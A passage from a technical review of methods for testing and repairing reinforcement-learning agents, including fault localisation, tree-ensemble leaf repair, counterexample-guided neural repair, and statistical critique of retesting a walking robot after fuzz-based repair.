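Testing adds computing time. With 1,000 pairs of situations and five runs of each situation, Eniser and colleagues' method would need 10,000 runs per test, or 500,000 over 50 tests. At ten walker episodes a second, that is about 14 hours. An engineer can shorten this by dropping a pair as soon as the agent does at least as well in the easier situation, because the method can then no longer report a weakness for that pair. If the two situations are equally difficult, each pair needs about two runs of each situation on average instead of five, and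 the total falls to between five and six hours.

Restarting from the middle of an episode can require changes to the simulator. Scherer had to modify the robot simulator and identified saved states only by their position on the map, so two states could count as the same even if the hazards around the robot were different. Starting each episode from the beginning of a recorded crash situation avoids this problem but makes episodes longer.

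## Repairs that guarantee a fix for every listed fault

Training on a crash will probably fix it, but this isn't guaranteed. Some Mario agents still failed a test after two repairs. Fine-tuning lowers the average error over thousands of transitions, and that average can fall even if a few crashes remain unfixed.

Some methods turn each known mistake into a constraint and reject any repaired policy that still makes the mistake, however well it does elsewhere. To use them, the engineer has to know which decision was the mistake and needs a type of policy for which a computer can solve the constraints.

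### Finding the one bad decision

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, locate the mistake in tasks where the agent picks from a finite list of actions and each action may have several outcomes. The safe region is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure whatever the outcomes. A fault is a decision inside this region that has at least one possible outcome outside it. An agent outside the region may still survive by luck, but no policy can guarantee survival.

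One of their test tasks is a truck that must not drive off the end of a line. In a simplified version without chance, the truck changes its speed v by one unit or keeps it, then moves v places. If it brakes at every step it moves v − 1 places, then v − 2, and so on. With d places left, it is in the safe region if

v(v − 1)/2 ≤ d

Suppose the truck starts at rest with 36 places ahead, accelerates six times, and drives off the end at step 10.

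| Step | Places left | Speed | Places needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 5 | 10 | Accelerate |
| 7 | 15 | 6 | 15 | Keep speed |
| 8 | 9 | 6 | 15 | Brake |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 10 | Brake |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 | Brake |

The fault is the decision at step 7. The three decisions after it were the best available, so a repair that discouraged braking at step 10 would make the truck drive worse.

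Most tasks have no such formula, so Jain and colleagues search for the fault. They start with the last state before the failure, check whether any policy could have stayed safe from there, and work backwards through the run. TarjanSafe, their fastest algorithm in most cases, tries one action at a time and follows all its possible outcomes. If any outcome leads to unavoidable danger, it tries the next action. A state is safe once the search finds an action with only safe outcomes. Looping forever also counts as safe, because the agent never fails.

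Working backwards saves time because the search stores its results. When it reaches step 7, it has already recorded that the states at steps 8 to 10 are unsafe.

This method found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. A run can contain several faults because the agent may return to the safe region by chance and then make another mistake. Checking one state usually took a fraction of a second. Proving that a state is unsafe can take much longer, since the search has to rule out every alternative. In the worst case, TarjanSafe's running time grows exponentially with the number of states. The method would not work directly on the walker, and neither would the search for Mario's safe runs.

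Correcting one decision is often not enough. For example, an agent that brakes at step 7 may speed up again at step 8. Jain and colleagues also looked for safe policies that differ from the agent's in at most one decision per run, and for a considerable fraction of the avoidable failures, no such policy existed.

### The debugging loop

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, combine fault analysis with repair in a loop:

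1. A fuzzer searches for runs that end in failure.
2. Fault analysis finds the faults in those runs and adds them to a list.
3. The repair step changes the policy so that it no longer takes the faulty action in any listed state.
4. The loop repeats until the fuzzer leads to no new faults. A verifier, which is a program that tries to prove that no run can fail, then checks the policy. If it finds a failing run instead, the loop returns to step 2.

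Each policy is a set of 20 decision trees, which Cascioli and colleagues trained to imitate neural networks that already performed the tasks. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the speed is below 5, and ends at a leaf that holds one number for each action. The policy adds up each action's numbers across the trees and takes the action with the highest total.

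Each state uses only one leaf per tree, so 20 leaves determine the decision. The repair leaves the questions alone and changes the leaf values from ν to ν′:

minimise ‖ν′ − ν‖₁

subject to Σ ν′(l, aᵢ) < max over a ≠ aᵢ of Σ ν′(l, a), for every listed fault (sᵢ, aᵢ)

The sums run over the leaves l that state sᵢ reaches, and ‖ν′ − ν‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the changes. The constraint makes some other action score higher than the faulty one. Keeping the changes small is meant to preserve the policy's behaviour elsewhere.

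Suppose the truck's policy has two trees, which give these values at step 7:

| | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Tree 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The truck keeps its speed because the total for keeping speed, 1.2, is more than the total for braking, 0.8. To reverse the decision, the leaf values have to change by slightly more than 0.4 in total. One solution lowers the first tree's value for keeping speed from 0.8 to 0.39. The total for keeping speed is then 0.79, so the truck brakes.

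The change also affects other states that reach the same leaf. Suppose another state reaches that leaf in the first tree but a different leaf in the second, whose values are 0.4 for keeping speed and 0.6 for braking. Before the repair, keeping speed scored 1.2 and braking scored 0.9, so the truck kept its speed. The repair lowers the score for keeping speed to 0.79, so the truck now brakes. If the truck was about to run out of road in that state too, the repair has also fixed an undiscovered fault. If it had plenty of room, it now brakes unnecessarily.

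The constraint guarantees a different action, but that action may also be a fault, in which case a later round can add it to the list. The policy can't run out of actions this way, because every state in the safe region has at least one action with only safe outcomes.

Sometimes no leaf values satisfy all the constraints. Two states may reach the same leaves in every tree, even though the truck must brake in one and must not brake in the other. In that case, the method adds a tree that separates the two states. All its leaves start at zero, so it has no effect until the solver changes them.

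Penalty trees are a simpler alternative. For each fault, the engineer adds one tree that subtracts a large number from the faulty action's score only in the state where the fault occurs. This gives the same guarantee for the listed faults, but it can't fix similar ones, and the policy grows by one tree per fault.

### Results on 13 kinds of task

Cascioli and colleagues tested the loop on 13 kinds of task, including stacking blocks, loading aircraft parts, driving trucks and balancing a pendulum. They ran it on up to 10,000 start states and evaluated the repaired policies on 10,000 others, except in five small instances where both sets contained every possible start state. They counted a start state as unsafe if any possible run from it failed. If there were too many runs to check, they sampled 100.

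The table shows seven of the 21 instances that they report in detail. The "after" columns refer to the leaf-value repair except where penalty trees are mentioned.

| Task | Faults | Unsafe starts before | Unsafe starts after | Unsafe starts with penalty trees | Runs reaching goal before | Runs reaching goal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft logistics, 5 jigs | 2,574 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 69.4% | 100% |
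| One-way truck, long line | 11,349 | 100% | 1.2% | 95.3% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Two-way truck, long line | 14,185 | 80.9% | 0.3% | 80.9% | 0% | 0% |
| One-way truck, long icy line with parking | 2,431 | 99.9% | 21.1% | 99.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Two-way truck, short icy line | 989 | 100% | 0% | 99.2% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Following a car | 2,224 | 22.4% | 0% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks, harder version | 15 | 1.3% | 0% | 0.9% | 91.8% | 37.3% |

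Two of the 21 instances ran out of time or memory, and one has no safe policy. The share of unsafe starts fell in all of the other 18 and reached zero in 14. The verifiers proved six of the repaired policies safe, which is stronger evidence than finding zero unsafe starts in a sample.

The comparison with penalty trees shows that most of the improvement came from states not on the list of faults. On the long two-way line, penalising 14,185 faults made no measurable difference to new starts, but changing the leaf values for the same faults removed nearly all the unsafe starts.

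The comparison puts penalty trees at somewhat of a disadvantage, though. The list of faults came from the loop with leaf-value repair, so some of them were found in partly repaired policies and may never have occurred in the original. And when a penalty tree rules out one action, the policy takes its next choice, which may be a fault that the loop did not record. Penalty trees would probably do better with their own rounds of fuzzing.

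Of the 19 instances that finished, the share of runs reaching the goal rose in nine, stayed the same in seven and fell in three. Cascioli and colleagues report that making policies safer did not make them less likely to reach the goal, and mention only block stacking as an exception. In block stacking, the repaired policy began to go round in circles, which the definition of safety allows. Their results also show a smaller drop on the short icy line. In three of the seven unchanged cases, the policy became safer but never reached the goal, either before or after the repair.

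The verifier changed the share of unsafe starts in only one case, the short icy two-way line, where fuzzing alone left 29.3% of starts unsafe. The verifier found failing runs that the fuzzer had missed, and fixing their faults brought the share to zero. Verification took six hours in that case, and in many others it hit its 12-hour limit.

### What the theorem needs

Cascioli and colleagues prove that repeating the first three steps fixes every fault in the original policy in finite time. If some policy is safe from every start, the full loop also ends with a policy proven safe.

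The proofs rely on the list only growing. With n safe states and m actions in each, it can hold at most n(m − 1) faults, because each state keeps at least one good action. If every fault eventually turns up, the loop must finish. These conditions are harder to meet than they appear.

The theorem applies only when the number of states is finite. That rules out three of the 13 tasks, including the pendulum, because their positions and speeds are real numbers. The repairs still worked well on those tasks. Storing each number in a fixed number of bits makes the number of states finite, but far too large for the theorem to be useful. The walker's 24 inputs at 32 bits each have 2⁷⁶⁸ possible combinations, or about 10²³¹.

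The fuzzer must also give every possible run some chance of appearing. A fuzzer that always follows the most dangerous-looking outcome breaks this condition because it never generates the other runs. Fuzzing from a fixed sample of starts also breaks it. In the larger tasks, the experiments fuzzed only from the same 10,000 starts, so fuzzing could not find a fault that the policy could reach only from other starts. The verifier could still find such a fault if it finished.

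Even when every run is possible, "finite time" can be very long. At ten runs a second, a run with a probability of one in a billion takes about three years on average to appear. Solving for new leaf values took seconds in most tasks, but it took 45 hours over 22 rounds for aircraft logistics with five jigs, and the solver ran out of time with six.

The loop is guaranteed to find a safe policy only if one exists. On one icy road, the truck can slip past its packages whatever it does, so every policy is unsafe. The loop fixed 23 faults there, but the verifier then found a failing run that contained no fault, and the loop stopped. The definition also doesn't account for probability, so an engineer who would accept one failure in a million runs needs a different safe region. Cascioli and colleagues leave fault analysis for that case to future work.

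### Counterexample-guided repair of neural networks

Changing one leaf affects only the states that reach it, and the total score is a sum of leaf values. In a neural network, almost any weight can affect the action in almost any state, and the output depends non-linearly on the weights. An engineer can still write the constraint "do not choose this action in this state", but a solver can no longer find the smallest change by treating the problem as a set of linear inequalities.

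Many researchers instead use counterexample-guided repair. A verifier finds an input where the network breaks a rule, the network is trained until it obeys the rule on every input found so far, and the process repeats. If the verifier finds no more such inputs, the network is proven to obey the rule everywhere. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* proves that this process ends for linear models and single neurons of a common type, but may never end when inputs are unbounded. It is not known whether it always ends for full networks with bounded inputs, such as the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

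Repair is also harder when an agent acts over many steps, because whether an action is safe depends on what happens afterwards. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, point out that each check requires a simulation and training through a whole episode makes the gradients explode. If each step multiplies the effect of a small change by 1.5, the effect is about 190,000 times as large after 30 steps.

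They propose training a safety critic, a second network that predicts how close an episode will come to failure. It estimates

V(s) = min over t of c(sₜ)

where c is zero or more in acceptable states and negative in failures. Suppose two aircraft must stay at least 150 metres apart, and c is their distance minus 150. If they are 900, 400, 120 and 600 metres apart at successive steps, the lowest value of c is −30, so V is −30 for that start.

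The repair maximises the expected reward while keeping the critic's estimate at zero or above for every listed start. Since the critic can be wrong, the algorithm alternates between two updates. It first trains the critic to give a negative value to every listed start that still fails, then trains the policy to bring the critic's estimates back to zero or above. It stops only when simulation shows that all the listed starts are safe, so if it finishes, it has fixed every listed crash.

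Boetius and Leue explain how the algorithm might fail to finish. The critic could lose what it learned about the original policy's faults, and repairs based on that critic could then return the policy to its old weights. Keeping the old failing episodes in the critic's training data prevents this particular cycle. The algorithm assumes an environment without randomness, and the paper contains no experiments, so nobody has shown that it works in practice.

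### Protecting what already works

*Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) offers a different guarantee, that the repair won't break behaviour a verifier has already proven correct. The method, ISAR, divides the possible starting states into small regions and verifies each one. It then makes random changes to the network's weights and rejects any change that causes a failure from starting states sampled from the protected regions. At the end, the verifier checks every region again.

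In tests on small networks that steer an underwater vehicle and drive the MountainCar, ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failed regions for the vehicle and 23.5% for the car, judged by 100 sampled starts per region. Every region that was verified before the repair was still verified afterwards. So ISAR may leave a known failure unfixed, but it doesn't make verified behaviour worse. The leaf-value repair, by contrast, fixes every listed fault but can disturb behaviour in other states, as it did in block stacking.

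Ordinary fine-tuning gave neither guarantee. On MountainCar, one reinforcement learning method repaired 23.9% of the failed regions, about the same as ISAR, but left 89.1% of the previously verified regions without a proof. Two methods that imitate a planning controller repaired less than 7% of the failed regions and also left about 90% of the verified regions without a proof. This was a poor test of imitation, though, because the controller succeeded from only 2 of the 8,173 failed starts and so provided very little training data.

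Lu and colleagues also tried a shield, which overrides the network's actions when it predicts danger. The shield's predictions were unreliable over long episodes. On MountainCar, it fixed 3.1% of the starts that had failed and caused failures from 41.8% of those that had succeeded.

### Proof and test results

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, get closer to the guarantee for decision trees while allowing continuous states. Their trained controllers divide the state space into finitely many cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. Their method, ReachECO, computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach. If a box touches a forbidden area, ReachECO works backwards to find cells where a different action would avoid this, and changes the action only in those cells.

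The method always ends, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown", because there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps. Given only a definition of a collision, it certified five cruise-control policies in about 19 seconds each. In the same task, a reinforcement learning method fine-tuned ordinary neural networks for 200,000 steps, and none of them was safe in every test.

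On a simulated car, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier could not rule out a failure after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify the controller. The tests may have missed a rare failure, or there may have been no danger, since the boxes also contain states the car can't reach.

Most repairs are supported by test results instead of proofs. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had a language model edit the weights of two failing policies. The MountainCar policy went from no successes to succeeding in all 1,024 episodes, and the lunar lander policy's success rate rose from zero to 85.6%. The approach is less reliable when the fault is small and specific. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a language model repaired 4 of 18 networks with one planted fault.

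*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) added a program that computes the exact probability that a policy meets a safety requirement. In one run, a language model corrected a policy until it took the best action in 98.4% of the states on a list, but the corrected policy no longer met the safety requirement. After one round of feedback from the program, the policy met the requirement again.

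Such proofs depend on an accurate model of the environment and are practical only for fairly small problems. Kresse and colleagues say the main challenge is scaling to systems with more dimensions. The walker's network is much larger than the ones Lu and colleagues verified, which had two layers of 16 or 32 neurons. Engineers still have to rely on testing for agents with networks the size of the walker's.

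## Measuring whether the repaired agent is more robust

Nobody can yet verify a network as large as the walker's, so researchers have to judge a repair by retesting the agent. Different retests can produce opposite results, as a comparison published by Kang and colleagues in July 2026 shows. They repaired the same walker six times, five with crashes from a fuzzer and once with crashes from random testing. Every repair used the same weighted replay and the same number of crash transitions.

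Each of the six testing methods then searched for crashes in each repaired walker for 12 hours, with the same settings and seeds as in the original search. That makes 36 retests, or 432 hours of testing even if each ran only once.

### Retesting with the fuzzer that supplied the crashes

In self-fuzzer evaluation, five of the six methods found fewer crashes after the repair. QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer (1,414, down from 2,418), MDPFuzz 19.5%, G-Model 14.1%, SeqDivFuzz 11.8% and random testing 8.1%. CureFuzz found 804 crashes both before and after the repair. All the drops are smaller than the 73% drop that He and colleagues measured on ACAS Xu.

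Kang and colleagues conclude that QDFuzz's crashes produced the largest gain, but their ranking varies both the crashes used for repair and the method used to count the remaining crashes. Using the same counting method for every repair is fairer. QDFuzz found 79.5% fewer crashes in the walker after repair with SeqDivFuzz's crashes, 59.3% fewer with MDPFuzz's, 57.7% fewer with CureFuzz's and 51.2% fewer with those from random testing. Repair with QDFuzz's own crashes ranked fifth out of six, with a 41.5% reduction. That figure therefore probably reflects how easily QDFuzz's count falls more than how useful its crashes are.

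### Retesting with the other fuzzers

The table shows how the number of crashes found changed after each repair, so a minus sign means fewer crashes. Each row is one repaired walker and each column is one testing method. The self-fuzzer results run diagonally from top left to bottom right.

| Crashes used for repair | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
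| None (crashes found before repair) | 4,399 | 8,952 | 804 | 773 | 85 | 2,418 |
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
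| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

The six self-fuzzer results average 15.8% fewer crashes, and none is an increase. The 30 cross-fuzzer results average only 3.8% fewer, and 12 are increases. The QDFuzz repair was the best of the six by self-fuzzer evaluation, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more crashes in the repaired walker than in the original. The CureFuzz repair looked harmless when CureFuzz retested it, but random testing found 47.8% more crashes.

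Only the repair with SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the count for all six methods. Kang and colleagues give the range of its improvements as 17.5% to 79.5% in their text, but their table shows three below 17.5% besides SeqDivFuzz's own, the lowest being 2.0%. They suggest that SeqDivFuzz does well because it abandons repetitive tests, which leaves more varied crashes to learn from. That is hard to reconcile with their diversity scores, in which SeqDivFuzz's crashes had the fewest kinds of fall and QDFuzz's the most. The repair may have done well because SeqDivFuzz had so few crashes that most of them fitted into the replay buffer, whereas the other repairs used a small sample of theirs. Luck in the fine-tuning could also explain the result, since the published results don't include the spread between repeated repairs.

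All six repairs lowered G-Model's count, by between 7.9% and 19.5%. Five of the six lowered QDFuzz's count by more than 40%, including the CureFuzz repair, which did badly against random testing and MDPFuzz. Since repairs based on such different crashes led to such similar changes, the cause may be something all the repairs share, such as the extra training.

As with the ACAS Xu repairs, there was no control to show whether the improvement came from the crashes or from the extra training. Kang and colleagues could have given a seventh walker the same 50,000 updates with ordinary transitions in place of the crashes. If QDFuzz had found 50% fewer crashes in that walker too, the repair that used QDFuzz's crashes would have gained nothing from them.

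### Fixed and new failures on random terrains

Kang and colleagues also ran each repaired walker on the same 1,000 random terrains where the original walker had a failure rate of 1.6%. For each repair, they report the new failure rate and the share of regression faults. After the MDPFuzz repair, the failure rate was 1.3%, with 0.9% regression faults.

They describe the regression figure only as a ratio within the test set, which most naturally means a share of all 1,000 tests. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), which has some of the same authors, also calculates it that way. A share of the 984 tests that the original walker passed would be almost the same number.

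On that reading, we can split the results into fixed and new failures. The original walker fell on 16 terrains. The MDPFuzz-repaired walker fell on 13, of which 9 were new. It therefore still fell on 4 of the original 16 and had learned to cross the other 12. The table shows the same calculation for every repair. Kang and colleagues report only the failure rates and regression shares, so the "fixed" column and the probabilities are inferences.

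| Crashes used for repair | Failures in 1,000 tests | Old failures fixed, of 16 | New failures | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 26 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 |
| MDPFuzz | 13 | 12 | 9 | 0.66 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 12 | 13 | 1.00 |
| G-Model | 13 | 14 | 11 | 0.69 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 14 | 14 | 1.00 |
| QDFuzz | 19 | 12 | 15 | 0.70 |

The last column comes from the exact McNemar test, which looks only at terrains where the outcome changed. If a repair makes the walker neither better nor worse overall, each changed terrain is equally likely to be a fixed failure or a new one, like a coin toss. With b fixed failures and c new ones, where b and c differ, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

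p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

For MDPFuzz, b is 12 and c is 9. In 21 coin tosses, a split of 12 to 9 or more uneven happens 66% of the time, so the drop from 1.6% to 1.3% is no evidence of an improvement. The rise to 1.9% after the QDFuzz repair is equally weak evidence of harm. The strongest result in the table is the rise to 2.6% after the repair that used crashes found by random testing, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

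The overall failure rate also doesn't show how many individual outcomes changed. It was still 1.6% after the SeqDivFuzz repair, but the walker apparently stopped falling on 14 terrains and started falling on 14 others.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the repairs. Mazouni and Gotlieb point out that the walker's simulator has random elements, and they fixed its random numbers so that the same start always led to the same result. If Kang and colleagues did not, a terrain could switch from fall to success by chance. In the extreme case that every terrain has the same 1.6% chance of a fall, running the unrepaired walker twice on 1,000 terrains would produce about 16 "fixed" failures and 16 "new" ones, which is close to the SeqDivFuzz row. Running the original walker a second time would show how many outcomes change without any repair.

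Regression faults are also common when engineers repair other neural networks. You et al. tested 16 repair methods on image classifiers and found that methods that change a model more tend to fix more errors but also cause more regressions. DeepRepair, which fine-tunes a classifier on images made to resemble its failures, caused regressions on an average of 0.48% of test images. I-REPAIR, which selects and retrains the weights most responsible for the errors, averaged 4.05%.

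The same regression rate matters more for an agent that rarely fails. One of the classifiers in You and colleagues' study was wrong on about 14% of its test images, so misclassifying another 1% would make little difference. For a walker that falls on 1.6% of terrains, new failures on 0.9% of terrains would cancel more than half of the gain from a perfect repair.

Kang and colleagues' text is inconsistent with their table here too. They write that repairs using crashes from G-Model, CureFuzz and random testing may have made the agent worse overall. In the table, the failure rate rose after repairs using crashes from random testing, CureFuzz and QDFuzz, but fell to 1.3% after the G-Model repair.

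A larger sample would have given clearer answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, a paired test needs roughly

n = 7.84 × d / δ²

terrains, where d is the share of terrains on which the outcome changes and δ is the difference in failure rate. For the MDPFuzz repair, d is 0.021 and δ is 0.003, so n is about 18,000. At ten episodes a second, that takes half an hour per walker. If the two walkers ran on separate random samples instead of the same terrains, each would need about 25,000.

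### What distorts crash counts

The 1,000 random terrains and the 12-hour random tests should give roughly similar results, since both draw terrains at random, but for two repairs the results changed in opposite directions. After the repair that used the crashes found by random testing, the 12-hour crash count fell by 8.1%, while failures on the 1,000 terrains rose from 16 to 26. After the G-Model repair, the 12-hour count rose by 27.6%, while failures on the 1,000 terrains fell from 16 to 13. Chance could explain some of this, because 16 failures is a small number. The rest may come from how the 12-hour tests count crashes.

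One problem is that the number of tests run in the retests is unknown. Random testing found 8,026 crashes in Kang and colleagues' main comparison, but its "before" count in the repair experiment is only 4,399, for what should be the same walker and the same 12 hours. An unlucky search can't explain the difference, because random testing doesn't search. At its usual crash rate of 1.8%, 4,399 crashes correspond to about 243,000 tests, little more than half as many as in the main comparison. The other methods' "before" counts are also lower than in the main comparison (QDFuzz's is 2,418 instead of 7,330), and the paper doesn't explain why.

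The computers may have been busier. If their speed also varied from one retest to the next, the changes in the table partly reflect speed. A walker that falls in the same share of tests as before would produce 47.8% more crashes if random testing ran 47.8% more tests.

The results depend heavily on the baseline. If we compare the repaired walkers with the averages from the main comparison instead, all seven increases outside the SeqDivFuzz column become decreases. The 47.8% rise after the CureFuzz repair becomes a 19% fall, and the 30.7% rise after the QDFuzz repair becomes a 2% fall. Kang and colleagues' baseline is probably better, since they say they used identical configurations before and after repair. Random testing and MDPFuzz also agree on the direction of the change for all six repairs, which would be unlikely if the counts were mostly noise. But both counts would also rise if a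 walker's tests happened to run faster.

Mazouni and Gotlieb avoided this problem by giving every method 5,000 tests instead of a number of hours, because a time limit makes the results depend on the hardware. A time limit can distort the results even if the computer's speed is constant, since a repair can change how long an episode lasts. If each test takes 20% longer, the fuzzer runs 17% fewer tests and finds about 17% fewer crashes, even if the agent is no safer. This drop is nearly as large as the improvement MDPFuzz measured.

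How much this matters depends on the task. If the walker's falls come at step 100 on average and all other tests run to step 300, removing every fall that MDPFuzz finds would lengthen the average test by only about 2%. The effect can be much larger in MountainCar, where an episode ends as soon as the car reaches the top, so a repaired car that climbs more cautiously makes almost every test longer. Kang and colleagues' main comparison includes the average number of mutations needed to find each crash, which doesn't depend on speed, but they don't report it for the repaired walkers.

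The small crash counts are another weakness. SeqDivFuzz found 85 crashes before its own repair and 75 after it. If crashes occur independently, two runs on the same walker would typically differ by about 13, so a drop of 10 could easily be chance. The increases in the SeqDivFuzz column are just as doubtful, because they reach only 98 to 105 crashes, and SeqDivFuzz averaged 97 on the unrepaired walker in the main comparison. Without that column, the repairs using crashes from random testing and MDPFuzz also reduced the count for every remaining method, so the SeqDivFuzz repair no longer stands out.

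Large counts can also vary between runs. MDPFuzz's results on the unrepaired walker had a standard deviation of about 9%, so two single runs would typically differ by about 13%. The 6.7% drop after the SeqDivFuzz repair is well below that typical difference, and the 19.5% drop after MDPFuzz's own repair is only one and a half times as large as it. Random testing's results varied by less than 1%, so the changes in them are too big to be chance differences between test runs, although differences in speed could still explain them.

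The number of crashes CureFuzz can find on the walker seems to be capped. In the main comparison it started from 1,000 seeds and found 1,000 crashes in each of the five runs, as if each seed could yield only one. The algorithm He and colleagues published contains no such rule, and CureFuzz found 140 crashes from 100 seeds in CARLA, so the limit may come from the way the program retires seeds on the walker. In the repair experiment, CureFuzz found between 785 and 804 crashes in every walker, while random testing found between 3,629 and 6,502. The 0% improvement is therefore almost no evidence of how well the CureFuzz repair worked. Recording how many tests CureFuzz needed to reach its limit would be more informative.

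Even an accurate crash count may not measure what the engineer cares about. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) re-examined MemLock, a fuzzer for ordinary software that found far more unique crashes than an older fuzzer, AFL. Tracing the crashes in three programs to their causes showed that MemLock had found three bugs and AFL four. Similarly, suppose a repair removes all of a walker's backward falls. MDPFuzz will then spend its time mutating seeds that lead to forward falls, and may report as many crashes as before. Clustering the falls before and after the repair would reveal the improvement, but Kang and colleagues report clusters only for the original walker.

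### A retest protocol

The following steps avoid most of these problems. The numbers suit the walker, and a slower simulator would need smaller ones.

1. Before the repair, set aside 20,000 random terrains and one fuzzer. Don't use either of them to supply training crashes or to choose the learning rate, the crash weight or the stopping point.
2. Run the original agent on the 20,000 terrains and save the result for each one. Fix the simulator's random numbers so that every agent faces the same conditions on a given terrain.
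3. Repair the original agent five times, changing only the random numbers used in training.
4. Train five control agents from the same starting point, with the same number of updates and the same learning rate, but with ordinary transitions instead of crashes.
5. Run all ten new agents on the 20,000 terrains. For each agent, count the old failures that it fixed and the new failures that it introduced.
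6. Put every new failure on a regression list, with the terrain and a recording of the fall. Run the list again after every later repair.
7. Run the unseen fuzzer on all eleven agents, from new seeds and for a fixed number of tests. Report the crashes per test and the number of different kinds of fall.

Step 1 is worth stating because You and colleagues found that some methods for repairing image classifiers had used part of the test data for the repair. Their own study used separate data for repairing a model, choosing the best version and testing it. New seeds in step 7 serve the same purpose. Kang and colleagues' cross-fuzzer tests all started from the seeds that had produced the training crashes, so the tests were less independent than they could have been.

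Fixing the random numbers isn't always possible. Mazouni and Gotlieb knew of no way to control CARLA completely, because it chooses at random which way vehicles turn at junctions. In that case the engineer can run each situation several times with each agent and compare the agents' failure rates.

Step 3 uses five repairs because a single repaired agent can turn out unusually good or bad by chance. Testing that agent more thoroughly gives a better estimate of how often it fails, but doesn't show whether the repair would work again. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) similarly argued for repeating fuzzing runs and comparing them statistically. Schloegel and colleagues found that the advice had limited effect, since 63% of 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 used no statistical test.

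They also warn that a test on very few runs can't find a statistically significant difference. The commonly used Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the results. With three repaired agents and three controls, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the two groups. Only two of these separate the groups completely, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With five agents in each group, there are 252 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.008. Schloegel and colleagues recommend ten or more runs, which is realistic for the walker but not for CARLA, where training is far slower.

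Adding a control can change the conclusion about a method. DARWIN is a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide which mutations to try. Schloegel and colleagues replaced the algorithm with random choices and found no significant difference in how much of the tested programs the fuzzer reached. An earlier comparison with a different fuzzer could not have shown this, because the two fuzzers also differed in other ways. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* compared its repaired Super Mario agents with agents given an equal number of ordinary training episodes, which is the right kind of control when a repair collects new episodes.

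The whole protocol is practical to run for the walker. Running each of the eleven agents on 20,000 terrains takes about six hours at ten episodes a second. If MDPFuzz is the unseen fuzzer, its 50,000 tests on each agent take about another 18 hours.

The next table shows invented results for one such experiment, with averages over the five agents in each group.

| | Original | Control | Repaired |
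|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on 20,000 random terrains | 320 | 310 | 240 |
| Old failures fixed | – | 90 | 200 |
| New failures | – | 80 | 120 |
| Crashes in 50,000 tests by the unseen fuzzer | 1,650 | 1,600 | 1,250 |

The failure rate fell from 1.6% to 1.2%. The repair reduced failures by 80 overall, about 70 due to training on the crashes and about 10 due to extra training. The repaired agents have 120 new failures and the controls have 80, so most of the regressions seem to come from fine-tuning itself. A lower learning rate might reduce them. The unseen fuzzer found 24% fewer crashes, which suggests that the improvement isn't limited to the kinds of crash used in training.

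If the unseen fuzzer had found 2,000 crashes instead, the two measures would conflict. The repaired walker would be safer on ordinary terrain, but a program searching for its weaknesses could trip it more easily. An engineer whose robot will meet only ordinary terrain might accept that, after checking which kinds of fall had become more common. But most engineers would reject the repair, despite its lower failure rate, if the 120 new failures on the regression list included falls on nearly flat ground, which the original walker always crossed.

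## What a finite set of discovered crashes cannot show or fix

An engineer can fix every crash on a long list and barely change how often the agent fails. The result depends on how common the fixed situations are and on how many others the repair breaks:

new failure rate = old failure rate − probability of situations fixed + probability of situations broken

For the MDPFuzz repair of the walker, this works out as 1.6% − 1.2% + 0.9% = 1.3%.

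Suppose that the walker's 1.6% failure rate comes from 102 separate weaknesses. One causes failures on 1.0% of terrains, another on 0.5%, and 100 rare ones on 0.001% each. Fixing 90 of the rare ones removes 88% of the weaknesses but lowers the failure rate only to 1.51%. Fixing just the largest lowers it to 0.6%. If either option also made the walker fail on another 0.1% of terrains, fixing the 90 rare weaknesses would leave the failure rate slightly higher than before, at 1.61%, while fixing the largest would still lower it to 0.7%.

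### Finding failures and improving reliability

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared two ways of testing software. In debug testing, the tester looks for failures wherever they expect to find them, while operational testing draws each input as often as it occurs in real use. A guided fuzzer does debug testing. Random testing of a walking robot is operational if the simulator draws each terrain as often as the robot will meet it.

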